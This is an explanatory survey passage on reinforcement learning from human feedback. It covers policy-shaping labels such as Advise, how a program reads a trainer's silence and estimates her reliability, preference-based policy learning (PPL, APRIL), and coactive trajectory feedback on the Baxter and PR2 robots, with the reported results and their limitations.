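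Another reviewer asked what would happen if a trainer raised her standards as the learner improved, as clicker trainers do. Advise would still count the early "rights", so later "wrongs" would have to cancel them one by one. Griffith and colleagues answered that the early labels would still lead the program to the useful part of the task, where it could learn from the environmental reward, but this works only if the task has such a reward.

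### Twenty-six people judge Pac-Man

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the simulated trainer, whose feedback was never affected by boredom, confusion or delay, with 26 volunteers. Each volunteer played Pac-Man for five minutes, practised giving feedback, and then judged two five-minute videos of the game on different boards. They pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". Pac-Man paused after every move, so it was clear which action each label referred to.

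Everyone judged the same moves, which the researchers had produced by playing the game themselves. With C set to 0.7, a Q-learning program then played 1,000 games using each person's labels as guidance. For comparison, Cederborg and colleagues used a simulated trainer that labeled any departure from a single winning policy as wrong.

| Source of the labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
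|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected people to do worse than the simulated trainer. They explain the result by pointing out that there are several ways to win. The simulated trainer labelled good moves as wrong when they were not part of its own plan, whereas people accepted them. So the result shows that human labels were useful, but also that this simulated trainer was a poor stand-in for an expert. The differences are less certain than the narrow error margins suggest, because Cederborg and colleagues calculated the margins from 780 learning runs, 30 for each of the 26 people, and runs that share a trainer are not independent evidence about trainers.

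They also used a gentler rule, which Griffith and colleagues had derived for tasks where several actions may be right:

probability that a is good = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

Under this rule, a label for one action carries no information about the others. In the elbow example, with C at 0.8, the three actions get 0.94, 0.5 and 0.2. After these are combined with the program's own policy, bending has a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.85 under the single-best-action rule. Holding still remains the most likely action at 0.50. However often the trainer says "right", this rule can at most double an action's odds against one she has not judged, because an unjudged action already counts as 0.5. Repeated "wrongs" can still push an action's probability close to zero. The rule is safer when a task has many good solutions, but praise has much less effect.

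### What does silence mean?

On average, the volunteers said nothing about 30% of the moves. TAMER ignores silence, and the prosthetic arm's program counted it as a reward of 0. In Advise, silence leaves Δ unchanged. Cederborg and colleagues tested whether a program could learn more by treating silence as a label.

The researchers first changed the instructions. After the two videos, they told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The volunteers then judged mirror images of the videos, so that they would see the same moves without recognising them.

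Telling people that silence meant "good" lowered the scores from 462 to 447 on the first board and from 413 to 371 on the second, which is no better than the simulated trainer. Telling them it meant "bad" made almost no difference, with scores of 459 and 410. The new instructions always came last, so tiredness may have contributed, but it can't easily explain why only one group did noticeably worse.

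Cederborg and colleagues then kept the labels given under the open instructions and changed only how the program interpreted silence. It learned best when it counted silence as "right", even for the people who had been told that silence meant "bad".

Counting silence as approval may have helped mainly by steering the program towards moves that a competent player had made, whatever the volunteers meant by their silence. The moves in the videos were much better than random, because people had made them, and the program learned better when Cederborg and colleagues replaced all the labels with "good" than when they replaced them all with "bad". The result therefore doesn't establish that people stay silent when they are content, although that would agree with Cobot's satisfied users. A beginner robot makes far more mistakes, and counting silence as approval could reinforce them. Cederborg and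 colleagues suggest learning the meaning of silence separately for each trainer.

A trainer may also be silent because she has left the room. *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) presents a program that, while the trainer is present, divides its choices evenly between actions she has not yet seen and actions she has approved. While she is away, it takes only approved actions wherever it has any. A robot putting away cups would then try new movements only when someone was there to judge them.

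They tested this on a robot arm that had to push a cup to a marked spot at the edge of a table. In simulation, with a trainer present for only 20 of 100 episodes, the program collected 44% more reward than ordinary policy shaping. With a trainer always present, the advantage shrank to 6%. Fourteen people then taught the physical robot, and the researchers excluded four because of robot or human error. Among the remaining ten, the difference over the first 20 episodes was small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79). The researchers also signaled to the robot when it had the trainer's attention, which a robot in a home would have to detect.

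### How far should a program trust its trainer?

Advise needs a value for C in advance, but nobody knows how reliable a new trainer will be. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) has the program estimate C. The program uses its own experience and the labels so far to calculate how likely an action is to be best, then checks how well the trainer's labels agree. Suppose it calculates a 90% chance that bending the elbow is best, and the trainer has called bending "right" four times and "wrong" once. Its estimate of C for that action is (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1) / 5 = 0.74. It recalculates the probabilities with the new C, repeats the process until the values stop changing, and averages its estimates over the states it visits.

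This method can learn from trainers who are usually wrong. If C is 0.2, the logarithm of C / (1 − C) is −1.39, so each "right" counts against an action as much as a "right" from a trainer whose C is 0.8 counts for it. In simulated Pac-Man, Yamagata and colleagues found that these two kinds of trainer were about equally helpful once the program had estimated C. When it assumed 0.8 for everyone, unreliable trainers severely damaged its learning. The earlier finding that overestimating C can be harmless came from a trainer who was right 80% of the time, and it does not hold for every trainer.

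Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a way to choose which actions the trainers label. After each episode, the trainers label the actions whose quality is most uncertain. They tested it on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the program controls the timing and dose of insulin. Four simulated trainers labelled actions correctly 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time.

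| Virtual patient | Time in the healthy range without labels | With labels on random actions | With labels on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having labels, and choosing which questions to ask added another five to eight percentage points. In an open grid game with many routes to success, this choice made almost no difference. All four trainers were simulated, using answers from the same trained program with random errors added. Real trainers are more likely to share misconceptions, and a program that compares trainers could rate them as reliable because they share a misconception.

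### From grids to robot arms

Advise keeps a separate count for every action in every state. A robot whose joint angles vary continuously almost never returns to exactly the same state, so nearly every count would stay at zero. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replaced the counts with a neural network that predicts how likely each action is to be right, including in states the trainer has never judged. They trained the network to allow for wrong labels. If it predicts that an action is right with probability y, it expects to receive the label "right" with probability:

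yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)

With C at 0.75, an action judged certain to be right still has a 25% chance of being labelled "wrong", so one contradictory label does not force a large correction.

Wei and colleagues tested their method, Deep Policy Shaping, on a simulated two-joint arm with five actions and a simulated trainer. They compared it with DQN-TAMER, which combines a neural network model of approval with a reinforcement learning program. When they tuned both methods, Deep Policy Shaping collected 7.7% more reward with perfect labels, 14.2% more with 75% correct labels and 4.2% less with 60% correct labels. Only the difference at 75% was significant in a direct comparison, and the overall test for that condition narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). With 100 randomly chosen settings, which is closer to how someone without time for tuning would use the method, Deep Policy Shaping was significantly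 better only when the labels were perfect.

The neural network also made the method less simple than Advise. Because the network might learn the trainer's errors, Wei and colleagues gradually reduced its influence during training. The designer has to choose the rate of this reduction, a kind of setting that Advise had made unnecessary.

Policy labels have worked on a physical robot when the task had few states and the robot could wait for an answer. In Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, a robot sorted four cups by colour while its trainer copied out words by hand at another table. The robot called the trainer over only if no action in the current state had received more "rights" than "wrongs", and never twice in quick succession. The twelve participants labelled an average of 3.0 of the robot's twelve actions and copied 136 words,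 compared with 5.8 actions and 77 words when they decided for themselves when to watch. The researchers found no loss in learning, but twelve actions is too short a test to reveal one, and the robot had already practised the task.

### A label comes after the mistake

A program receives the label "wrong" only after it has acted, however well it interprets the label. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) criticizes policy shaping for this and has an advisor suggest or forbid an action before the program takes it. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2018), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, also reduce the problem by using language to transfer guidance to versions of Frogger that the program has not seen.

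Labels can also frustrate the people who give them. Krening and Feigh (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, asked 24 people without machine learning expertise to train two programs to rescue an injured person in a video game. One used policy shaping to learn from spoken praise and criticism. The other followed spoken directions such as "left", kept going that way for several steps, and stored the direction for next time. People found the policy-shaping program more frustrating, less intelligent and less clear in how it used their feedback. It also took longer to train, although they gave both programs about the same amount of input.

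Part of the difference probably came from how each program interpreted people's words. People could criticise one program in any words, which software trained on film reviews then classified as positive or negative, whereas the other program only had to recognise four words. A direction also contains more information, since "left" immediately identifies the best action, while "wrong" only counts against one action. Because each label in policy shaping only changes an action's probability, the robot may repeat a wrong move straight after the trainer has corrected it.

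## How can a robot learn from comparisons of whole behaviours?

Approval and policy labels both require the trainer to judge particular actions. With a swarm of robots she often can't. She can see that the group covered more ground than last time, but not which turn by which robot made the difference. Akrour and colleagues designed Preference-based Policy Learning (PPL) for trainers in this position. The program repeats four steps:

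1. The robot runs a policy for a fixed time while the trainer watches.
2. The trainer ranks this policy against the ones she has already seen.
3. The program fits a *return estimate*, a function that scores behaviour and agrees with her rankings as far as possible.
4. The robot tries new policies on its own, scores them with the estimate and picks one to show her next.

The fourth step saves the trainer time because the program discards unpromising policies before she has to watch them. She also judges only movements that the robot can make, whereas a human demonstration may not suit the robot's body.

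### Scoring behaviour instead of network weights

In the robot experiments, the policy was a small neural network with 121 adjustable weights that turned eight infrared sensor readings into two motor commands. The program could try to learn the trainer's rankings as a function of these weights, but two networks with almost identical weights can behave differently and deserve opposite judgments. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) explain in *APRIL* that a tiny change in the weights can make a robot turn right instead of left at an obstacle, after which it may end up somewhere else entirely.

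PPL instead describes each policy by what the robot sensed and did. At every time step, the robot logs ten numbers, one for each sensor and motor. The program keeps a list of distinct readings, which Akrour and colleagues call *sensori-motor states*. It adds a new reading if it differs from each existing entry by more than a threshold ε in at least one of the ten numbers. With ε at 0.45, the list stayed below 1,000 entries.

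The program then describes a run by the share of time the robot spent in each of these states, without anyone having to define walls or corridors for it. If a new state appears in a later run, the earlier runs get a 0 for it and their other numbers stay the same.

Akrour and colleagues see the growth of the list as the method's main limitation. If the readings vary in three independent ways, halving ε gives roughly eight times as many states. The description also leaves out the order of events, so a robot that visits a charger and then a door looks the same as one that visits the door first. It also can't distinguish places that give the same sensor readings. The infrared sensors had a range of 6 centimetres, so every spot far from a wall looked alike.

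Later researchers kept the basic idea. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) counts how often a trajectory visits each combination of state and action, and scores the trajectory with a weighted sum of these counts.

### Turning rankings into scores

PPL's return estimate is also a weighted sum. If μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the shares of time, the score is:

J(μ) = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + …

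The program chooses the weights w by solving this problem:

minimise ½(w₁² + w₂² + …) + C × (sum of all the ξ)

subject to J(better run) − J(worse run) ≥ 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0, for every ranked pair

The number 1 is the *margin*, the lead the better run should have. Each pair has its own *slack* ξ, the amount by which it falls short of the margin. Without slack, the problem would have no solution if the trainer contradicted herself or if no weighted sum could reproduce her ranking. C sets the penalty on slack relative to the penalty on large weights.

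Suppose a trainer wants a robot to explore the middle of a room. She has seen three policies and prefers policy 3 to policy 2, and policy 2 to policy 1.

| Policy | Share of time pressed against a wall | Share of time following a wall | Share of time in the open | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With C at 1, the value that Akrour and colleagues report, the best weights are −1 for being pressed against a wall, 0 for following one and 1 for being in the open. The resulting scores match the trainer's ranking, but policy 2's score is only 0.5 away from each of the others, so those two pairs each have a slack of 0.5. Doubling the weights would remove the slack but raise the objective being minimised from 2 to 4.

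The program can now score a policy that the trainer has never seen. If a robot spends 10% of its time against a wall, 20% following one and 70% in the open, its policy scores 0.6. The program predicts that she would prefer this policy to all three.

The weights reflect only what has separated better policies from worse ones so far. Following a wall may get a high weight while most policies get stuck in corners, then lose it once the robot can cross the room. By contrast, the estimate of the best possible return from a state can only rise as the program finds better policies.

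Ranking each new policy against all the earlier ones produces many pairs, 741 after 39 policies, but the trainer doesn't have to judge every pair. She can place the 39th policy in an ordered list with at most six comparisons if she remembers the earlier runs or can watch them again. In the version of PPL that Akrour and colleagues describe in *APRIL*, she compares each new run only with the best one so far.

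### Searching beyond what the trainer has seen

If none of the policies the trainer has ranked visited a state, that state has a weight of 0. The return estimate therefore gives the program no reason to look for new states. To correct this, PPL adds an exploration term and searches for policies with a high value of:

F(μ) = J(μ) + αE(μ)

E(μ) is the difference between the candidate and the most similar policy the trainer has seen. To compare two policies, the program counts the states that only the first visits (a), that only the second visits (b) and that both visit (c):

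difference = (a + b − c) / (√(a + c) × √(b + c))

Two policies that visit exactly the same states have a difference of −1. If each visits six states and they share two of them, the difference is (4 + 4 − 2) / 6 = 1.

α sets how much weight exploration gets. It rises when a new policy beats all the earlier ones and falls otherwise, so the program explores more while it is finding better policies. To find a candidate, the program makes seven random variations of the current network, keeps the best according to F, and repeats this for several rounds. The robot must run every variation so the program can score it, but the trainer sees only the final choice.

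Akrour and colleagues proved that this process works on RiverSwim, an artificial problem with N positions in a row. The program starts at the left and must reach the right-hand end. Its policy assigns "left" or "right" to each position, so how far it gets depends only on where the first "left" is. The trainer always prefers the policy that gets further.

A policy that goes one position beyond the current best has the same return estimate as the current best, because the new position has a weight of 0. The exploration term breaks the tie, so the program shows this policy to the trainer, and her answer gives the new position a positive weight. Each random variation of the best policy has a probability of at least 1/(eN) of going exactly one position further, which is about 3.7% with ten positions.

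The proof assumes that the trainer never makes a mistake and that α is small enough. It also uses a record of which positions the program visited instead of shares of time, and a list of lefts and rights instead of the neural network. RiverSwim has no dead ends, since going further right is always progress. The proof therefore explains why PPL needs both terms, but it doesn't guarantee that a robot will get through a maze.

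### A maze and a pair of robots

Akrour and colleagues tested PPL in a public robot simulator so that others could reproduce the results. They simulated the trainer with a formula and averaged each result over 41 runs. They compared PPL with Expert-Only, in which the search used the simulated trainer's preferences directly instead of a return estimate. They also compared it with *novelty search*, which ignores preferences and looks for policies unlike the earlier ones.

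In the maze, the robot had 2,000 time steps to reach a zone at the far end, and a perfect run took about 1,000. The simulated trainer ranked a run higher if the robot got closer to the zone or reached it sooner. In another task, two robots following the same policy started at random positions and had to explore an arena together. The trainer's formula counted the floor tiles that either robot explored while the two were close. This was difficult because most policies let the robots drift apart, and their sensors could barely distinguish another robot from an obstacle.

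| Task | PPL | Preferences used directly | Novelty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the far corner of a 4×4 grid and stay there | First optimal policy at about the 30th demonstration | No figure reported | First optimal policy at the 20th demonstration |
| Cross the maze | 39 demonstrations | 140 demonstrations | Worse than using preferences directly |
| Explore with two robots | About ten times faster than using preferences directly | Slower than PPL | Slightly worse than using preferences directly |

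In the maze, Akrour and colleagues also tried fitting the return estimate to the network's 121 weights instead of the behavioural description. The program learned very little and was no faster than one that used preferences directly. Since only the input to the estimate had changed, this is good evidence that the behavioural description made the difference.

Novelty search did well on the grid, probably because the grid allows so few behaviours that trying something different each time soon finds a good one. But it found only two optimal policies in its first 100 demonstrations, while PPL found about 25. In the maze, there are far more ways to behave differently without getting closer to the exit.

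Akrour and colleagues also tried choosing the first two policies carefully, because random ones tend to be dull and hard to rank. They picked one that spread its time over many states and another that differed from it as much as possible. This made no real difference after the first few demonstrations.

These experiments don't test the situation that motivated PPL. They used two robots rather than a swarm, and the simulated trainer measured distances exactly. It could also compare any number of runs without the limits of human fatigue or memory.

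In a follow-up by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, a person judged a physical robot. A small wheeled e-puck robot with a camera had to drive up to another robot whose lights were on. After each attempt, the person activated the e-puck's front sensors for "better than the best so far", its back sensors for "worse" or its side sensors for "neither". In all five training sessions, the robot was reaching its target after five judgments. In one session the person made a mistake, and the weight on "nothing in sight" rose above all the others, but the program recovered after the next judgment.

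In this experiment, the weights of some states between the start and the target rose early and then fell, as Akrour and colleagues had expected. They had defined the 16 states by hand, from the target's distance and direction, and had given the program a model of how its actions would change the state. The result shows that a few human comparisons can teach a robot a simple task, but it does not show that PPL's automatic description works outside a simulator.

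PPL also applies the trainer's judgment to the whole run, even if she liked or disliked only part of it. Akrour and colleagues suggested adapting the method to find that part.

### Comparing two actions in the same state

Comparing actions instead of whole policies locates the important decision more directly. The program might prompt a person to choose whether a robot arm's elbow should bend or extend from its current angle. The answer depends on what happens afterwards, as with the elbow's detour around the table.

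The program can compare two actions in a state using *roll-outs*. It starts from that state, tries one action and follows its current policy to the end of the task. It then returns to the same state and does the same with the other action. After several roll-outs of each, it records which action led to better results, or records nothing if the difference is unclear. From many such records, it learns to rank the actions in any state. Its new policy takes the top-ranked action, and the process repeats.

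In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues contrast this method, which ranks actions for a given state and current policy, with their own method, PPL, which ranks the policies themselves. Action comparisons identify which decision was better, so they leave less credit assignment. They can also be useful when no action is clearly the best. In one simulated pole-balancing task with nine possible pushes, only about 27% of the sampled states had a push that clearly beat all the others, but about 78% had at least one pair with a clear winner.

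Roll-outs require the program to return to the same state repeatedly, which is easy in a simulator but very hard with a physical robot. PPL avoids this requirement, although its search still needs many runs. According to *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), trajectory comparisons have become the most common type of comparison.

Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, use simulated cancer treatment to show why a designer might want comparisons. The program should put avoiding the patient's death above everything else, but standard reinforcement learning can't handle an infinitely negative reward, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite one. With comparisons, a treatment that the patient survives ranks above one that she doesn't.

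If one treatment shrinks the tumour more but is more toxic, a program that learns from comparisons of actions can leave the pair unranked. PPL gives every run a single score, so its estimate must rank one treatment above the other or score them equally.

### Carrying a knife past a customer

Many robot arms already have a planner that finds a collision-free path, but people also care about how the arm moves. They don't want it to swing a knife past a customer or carry water over a laptop, and an engineer can't anticipate every such case. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, let people teach these preferences to Baxter, a robot with two seven-jointed arms, in grocery checkout tasks. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, added household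 tasks and a second robot, the PR2.

For each task, the planner produces several trajectories and the program ranks them by a weighted sum of their features. The user watches them in a simulator, so a bad trajectory harms nobody. She can accept the top one or click on the first lower-ranked one she thinks is better. Holding Baxter by the wrist makes its arm feel light, so she can also move the arm to correct one point on the path. The PR2 has no such mode, so users move the point on a screen.

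The program then updates its weights:

new weights = old weights + features of the improved trajectory − features of the proposed trajectory

Suppose one feature is the smallest distance between the knife and the customer. The robot proposes a trajectory that passes 0.1 metres away, and the user picks one that stays 0.5 metres away. The weight on distance rises by 0.4, so trajectories that keep the knife further away score higher in the next ranking. Unlike PPL, this method doesn't have to store old comparisons or solve an optimisation problem after each new one.

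The features are much more informative than PPL's, because Jain and colleagues designed them by hand. They include the position of the elbow, the tilt of the object and its distance from nearby surfaces. Other features combine the properties of two objects, such as "liquid" and "electronic", so what the program learns from water near a laptop also applies to coffee near a phone. The program needs these properties in advance, and Jain and colleagues assumed in their experiments that it had them.

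The user only has to improve the robot's proposal, not show it the best trajectory. Suppose she closes, on average, a fraction α of the gap between the proposal and the best trajectory. Jain and colleagues prove that after T rounds the average shortfall is at most proportional to 1/(α√T), provided a weighted sum of the features can represent her preferences. A user who closes a tenth of the gap may therefore need 100 times as many rounds to get the same guarantee as someone who always shows the best trajectory. If her feedback often falls short of that improvement, the bound has an additional term and the shortfall may not disappear.

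To measure performance, Jain and colleagues had experts rate 1,300 grocery trajectories and 2,100 household ones from 1 to 5. They did not give these ratings to the learning program. The table gives the rating of the top-ranked trajectory as a percentage of the best available rating, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

| Method | Grocery tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that only avoids collisions | 40% | 38% |
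| Planner with hand-written preferences | 57% | 44% |
| Program that treats every improvement as the best possible trajectory | 45% | 54% |
| Jain and colleagues' method | 89% | 85% |

The third program did badly because it treated each small improvement as perfect, which made the improvements contradict one another. A trajectory that was better than a poor proposal in one round may be worse than the proposal in a later round. Hand-written preferences worked for simple rules, such as keeping a glass upright, but Jain and colleagues found it hard to write rules such as not moving heavy objects over fragile ones.

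Five people with no connection to the project then trained Baxter on ten grocery tasks, working on each until they were satisfied. On average, they chose from the ranked list three times, corrected the arm twice and spent 5.5 minutes per task. The slowest person took 7.8 minutes, which Jain and colleagues attribute to strict preferences and early trouble with the system. Two more people trained the PR2 with a similar amount of feedback, but Jain and colleagues did not report their times because both already knew the robot's software.

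The Baxter users each rated their own results between 3.0 and 4.4 out of 5 on average. Their ratings of their own and other people's results differed by an average of 0.6, which Jain and colleagues interpret as a sign that preferences varied slightly. But two of the five users rated other people's results higher than their own, so the study offers little evidence that the robot had learned personal tastes.

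Baxter needed only five pieces of feedback, compared with PPL's 39 demonstrations, but it also had less to learn. Its planner could already find trajectories to the goal, so the program only had to learn which ones people liked, while PPL had to learn the movement itself. Two of the five pieces of feedback were also physical corrections, which contain more information than a choice between trajectories. People relied on corrections more as the tasks got harder, when every trajectory on the list could be bad and choosing the best one would not have fixed the problem.

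## How few comparisons are enough, and what if the judge is wrong?

PPL needed 39 demonstrations to get a simulated robot through a maze, with a simulated trainer that never made a mistake. Akrour and colleagues tried to lower that number with APRIL (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning), which chooses more carefully what to show the trainer next. PPL scores new policies with a single return estimate, or *utility function*, plus a bonus for novelty. APRIL drops the bonus and considers every utility function that fits the trainer's past answers.

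### Which trajectory should the trainer see next?

In the earlier example, the trainer preferred a slow reach that stopped at the pose to a fast one that overshot it. Suppose three utility functions fit her choice and are equally likely. The slow reach is the best so far, and the program has two candidates to show her next.

| Possible utility function | Slow reach (best so far) | Slightly steadier slow reach | Fast reach without overshoot |
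|---|---|---|---|
| She likes speed but dislikes overshooting more | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| She dislikes overshooting and hardly cares about speed | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| She distrusts speed | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 5.67 |

The steadier reach has the highest average, but all three functions predict that she will prefer it, so her answer would not help distinguish them. The functions disagree about the fast reach. If she prefers it, the program can rule out the third function and has a trajectory that scores 8 on average under the other two. If she rejects it, only the third function is left, and the program still has the slow reach, which scores 5.

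The *expected utility of selection* (EUS) combines these two outcomes:

EUS = P(new wins) × average score of the new trajectory where it wins + P(old wins) × average score of the old trajectory where it wins

This is 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 5 = 7 for the fast reach and 6 for the steadier one, so the program shows her the fast reach. A poor score under the third function doesn't lower the EUS, because she can reject the trajectory. Ignoring the poor score makes sense when the worst result is a wasted demonstration, but not when a fast arm might hit someone.

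Akrour and colleagues call the set of utility functions that fit her answers the *version space*. A program designed only to learn her utility function would look for questions that split this set in half. APRIL is designed to find a good policy, so it also considers how good the winning trajectory would be. Its criterion, EUS, comes from Viappiani and Boutilier's work on recommender systems, where a user picks one item from several. They proved that questions chosen by EUS are close to the best possible.

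### Two approximations

A real version space contains infinitely many functions, each with a weight for every sensori-motor state, so APRIL can't go through them one by one. Instead it solves PPL's ranking problem twice for each candidate trajectory, once as if the trainer had said "better than the best so far" and once as if she had said "worse". It then makes two approximations.

- It uses each solution in place of the average of all the functions that agree with that answer. In geometric terms, it replaces the centre of mass of a region with the centre of the largest ball that fits inside.
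- It estimates how likely each answer is from how hard the answer was to fit. If fitting it takes large weights or a lot of slack, the minimised objective F is high, and the answer counts for less.

If w⁺ and w⁻ are the two solutions, the criterion becomes:

approximate EUS = (new trajectory's score under w⁺) / F(w⁺) + (old trajectory's score under w⁻) / F(w⁻)

The factors 1/F(w⁺) and 1/F(w⁻) need not add up to 1, so they only roughly approximate probabilities. With these approximations, APRIL's questions are no longer guaranteed to be close to the best possible.

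Akrour and colleagues tested the approximation on an artificial problem with 1,000 random points in place of trajectories. It did about as well as an EUS estimate based on 10,000 sampled utility functions. As they raised the number of weights from 10 to 100, the approximation gradually did worse, and its advantage over choosing points at random began to shrink. PPL's descriptions of robot behaviour could have several hundred weights, more than this test covered.

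### Fifteen answers or one demonstration

The main tests compared APRIL with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstration. One task was Mountain Car. In the other, the program chose a cancer patient's drug dose each month for a year, based on tumour size and toxicity. A formula simulated the trainer. Akrour and colleagues averaged the results over 101 runs.

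| | Mountain Car | Cancer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| What the simulated trainer preferred | Reaching the top sooner or, failing that, getting closer to it | A lower sum of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months |
| Weights in the policy's neural network | 37 | 397 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Optimal policy after about 7 iterations | Optimal policy in the 2nd iteration |
| APRIL | Caught up after 15 comparisons | Caught up after 15 comparisons |
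| CMA-ES, a general-purpose search method | Did not catch up | Did not catch up |

Iterations of inverse reinforcement learning are not equivalent to comparisons, because the method asks the expert nothing after the demonstration. However, it needs a very good demonstration. In their 2013 talk, *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer report that the method was given the best of 1,000 trajectories. They conclude that demonstrating the target behaviour is worth about 15 yes-or-no answers. This estimate comes from two simulated problems with two state variables each, so it may not apply to a robot arm.

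The demonstration was especially informative in the cancer task. A well-treated patient probably spends much of the year with no tumour and no toxicity, so inverse reinforcement learning immediately gives that state the highest weight. In Mountain Car, the run stops when the car reaches the top, so the goal never appears in the description of the run, and the algorithm has to learn negative weights for all the other states.

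In the talk, APRIL did significantly better than PPL on the cancer task. This result is more relevant to whether choosing the questions carefully made a difference, which neither comparison in the table shows.

### Allowing for mistakes

APRIL assumes that the trainer always answers correctly. When Akrour and colleagues tried it on a physical robot, they found they could not ignore the trainer's errors. Comparisons are hardest when two trajectories are about equally good, which happens early in training, when everything the robot does is useless, and again at the end, when most of it is fine.

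Their 2013 follow-up, *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, builds this into the program. Let z be the new trajectory's score minus the old one's, under the trainer's true utility function. If the difference is larger than a threshold δ in either direction, she always answers correctly. Otherwise:

P("better") = 1/2 + z / (2δ)

With δ at 4, a trajectory that is better by 1 point gets the right answer 62.5% of the time. The program doesn't know δ. It assumes that every value from 0 to a maximum M is equally likely, and that δ may change from one answer to the next, since the trainer can lose concentration or change her mind. Averaging over δ gives:

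P("better") = 1/2 + z / (2M) × [1 + ln(M / |z|)]

Each answer now makes some utility functions more likely and others less likely, but usually doesn't rule any out. The next table applies the formula to the fast reach, with M set to 8.

| Possible utility function | z for the fast reach | Chance she says "better" | Probability of the function if she says "worse" | Probability of the function if she says "neither" |
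|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes speed but dislikes overshooting more | 5 | 96% | 3% | 12% |
| She dislikes overshooting and hardly cares about speed | 1 | 69% | 24% | 66% |
| She distrusts speed | −4 | 8% | 73% | 22% |

If the first function is the true one and she says "worse" by mistake, its probability falls from 33% to 3%, but later answers can raise it again. She can answer "neither is better" when both trajectories are equally bad. The program treats this as though she had given both answers, "better" and "worse", which favours functions that score the two trajectories almost equally.

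The formula gives a mistake zero probability when the trajectories differ by M or more. If M is too low, one careless answer about an obvious case can permanently rule out her true utility function.

The trainer's errors do limited harm, because people mostly make them when the choice matters little. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, proved that errors lower the EUS of any question by at most about M/20. The loss is greatest when the two trajectories differ in value by about 0.28M, a difference that matters but that the trainer still gets wrong 18% of the time. A program can therefore choose its questions as if she made no errors, which is easier to compute, and still allow for errors when it interprets her answers. The related guarantee that the question is near-optimal holds only if the program finds the best pair of trajectories. In practice it may not, because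 it always reuses the best trajectory so far as one of the pair, to spare the trainer a second demonstration, and its search for the other may miss the best one.

### Five answers on a physical robot

The e-puck robot that learned to drive up to another robot after five judgments used this noise model. Akrour and colleagues set up much of the problem by hand before the first judgment. Besides the 16 hand-made states, they defined five *macro-actions*: stay still, drive forward for three time steps, drive backward for three, turn left, and turn right. They also gave the program a transition model, which lists how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

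A policy assigns one of five actions to each of 16 states, so there are about 153 billion possible policies. Identifying one of them with certainty would take 38 yes-or-no answers. But the trainer only had to communicate which state was the goal, and four such answers are enough to identify one state in 16. The program could then use the transition model to calculate how to get there, without trying anything on the robot. So five judgments is plausible for this task, but a robot that had to discover its own states and learn how its wheels work would need much more practice, and probably more judgments.

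The researchers themselves were the trainers, and they may have made two mistakes. The one already described came at the third answer, and Akrour and colleagues also attribute a dip in average performance at the sixth step to an error. We can't tell whether the "neither" answer helped. *Interactive Robot Education* reports what seem to be the same five sessions but mentions only "better" and "worse".

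A simulated grid with 25 cells was harder, partly because the robot stayed where it was half the time it tried to move. After 60 answers from a simulated trainer, only 75% of 41 runs had reached the target behaviour. Akrour and colleagues blame the limited number of utility functions that the program sampled. They also think the trainer's standard was too coarse. The trainer ranked trajectories by how soon they reached the goal and didn't reward the robot for staying there, so the program kept exploring after it had found the goal.

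### Comparing ten steps at a time

Watching a whole run is tedious, and the trainer has to remember the best earlier run to compare it with. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) uses short clips instead. The program picks a starting state and shows two trajectories from it, each usually ten steps long. The trainer says which one looks more like the behaviour she wants.

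Their program keeps a probability distribution over policies, where APRIL considers utility functions. For each possible target policy, it simulates what that policy would do from the same starting state and measures how far each clip is from it. The distance adds up the differences in states and actions at every step. If the first clip is at distance d₁ and the second at distance d₂:

P(she prefers the first) = Φ((d₂ − d₁) / σ)

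Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ sets how often the judge makes mistakes. With σ at 1, distances of 1 and 2 give the first clip an 84% chance of being chosen. Her answer raises the probability of the policies that make that answer likely.

Under this model, the trainer judges how closely each clip resembles a good policy, not how much progress it shows. In Mountain Car, the right choice may be the clip in which the car backs away from the goal to gather momentum. A trainer who always picks the clip that ends nearer the goal would mislead the program, just as she would mislead TAMER.

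Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of choosing questions. *Query by disagreement* draws two policies from the current distribution and shows their clips if they differ enough. *Expected belief change* generates many possible questions and picks the one whose answer should change the distribution most. The second was slightly better in three of the four tasks but took about ten times as long to compute.

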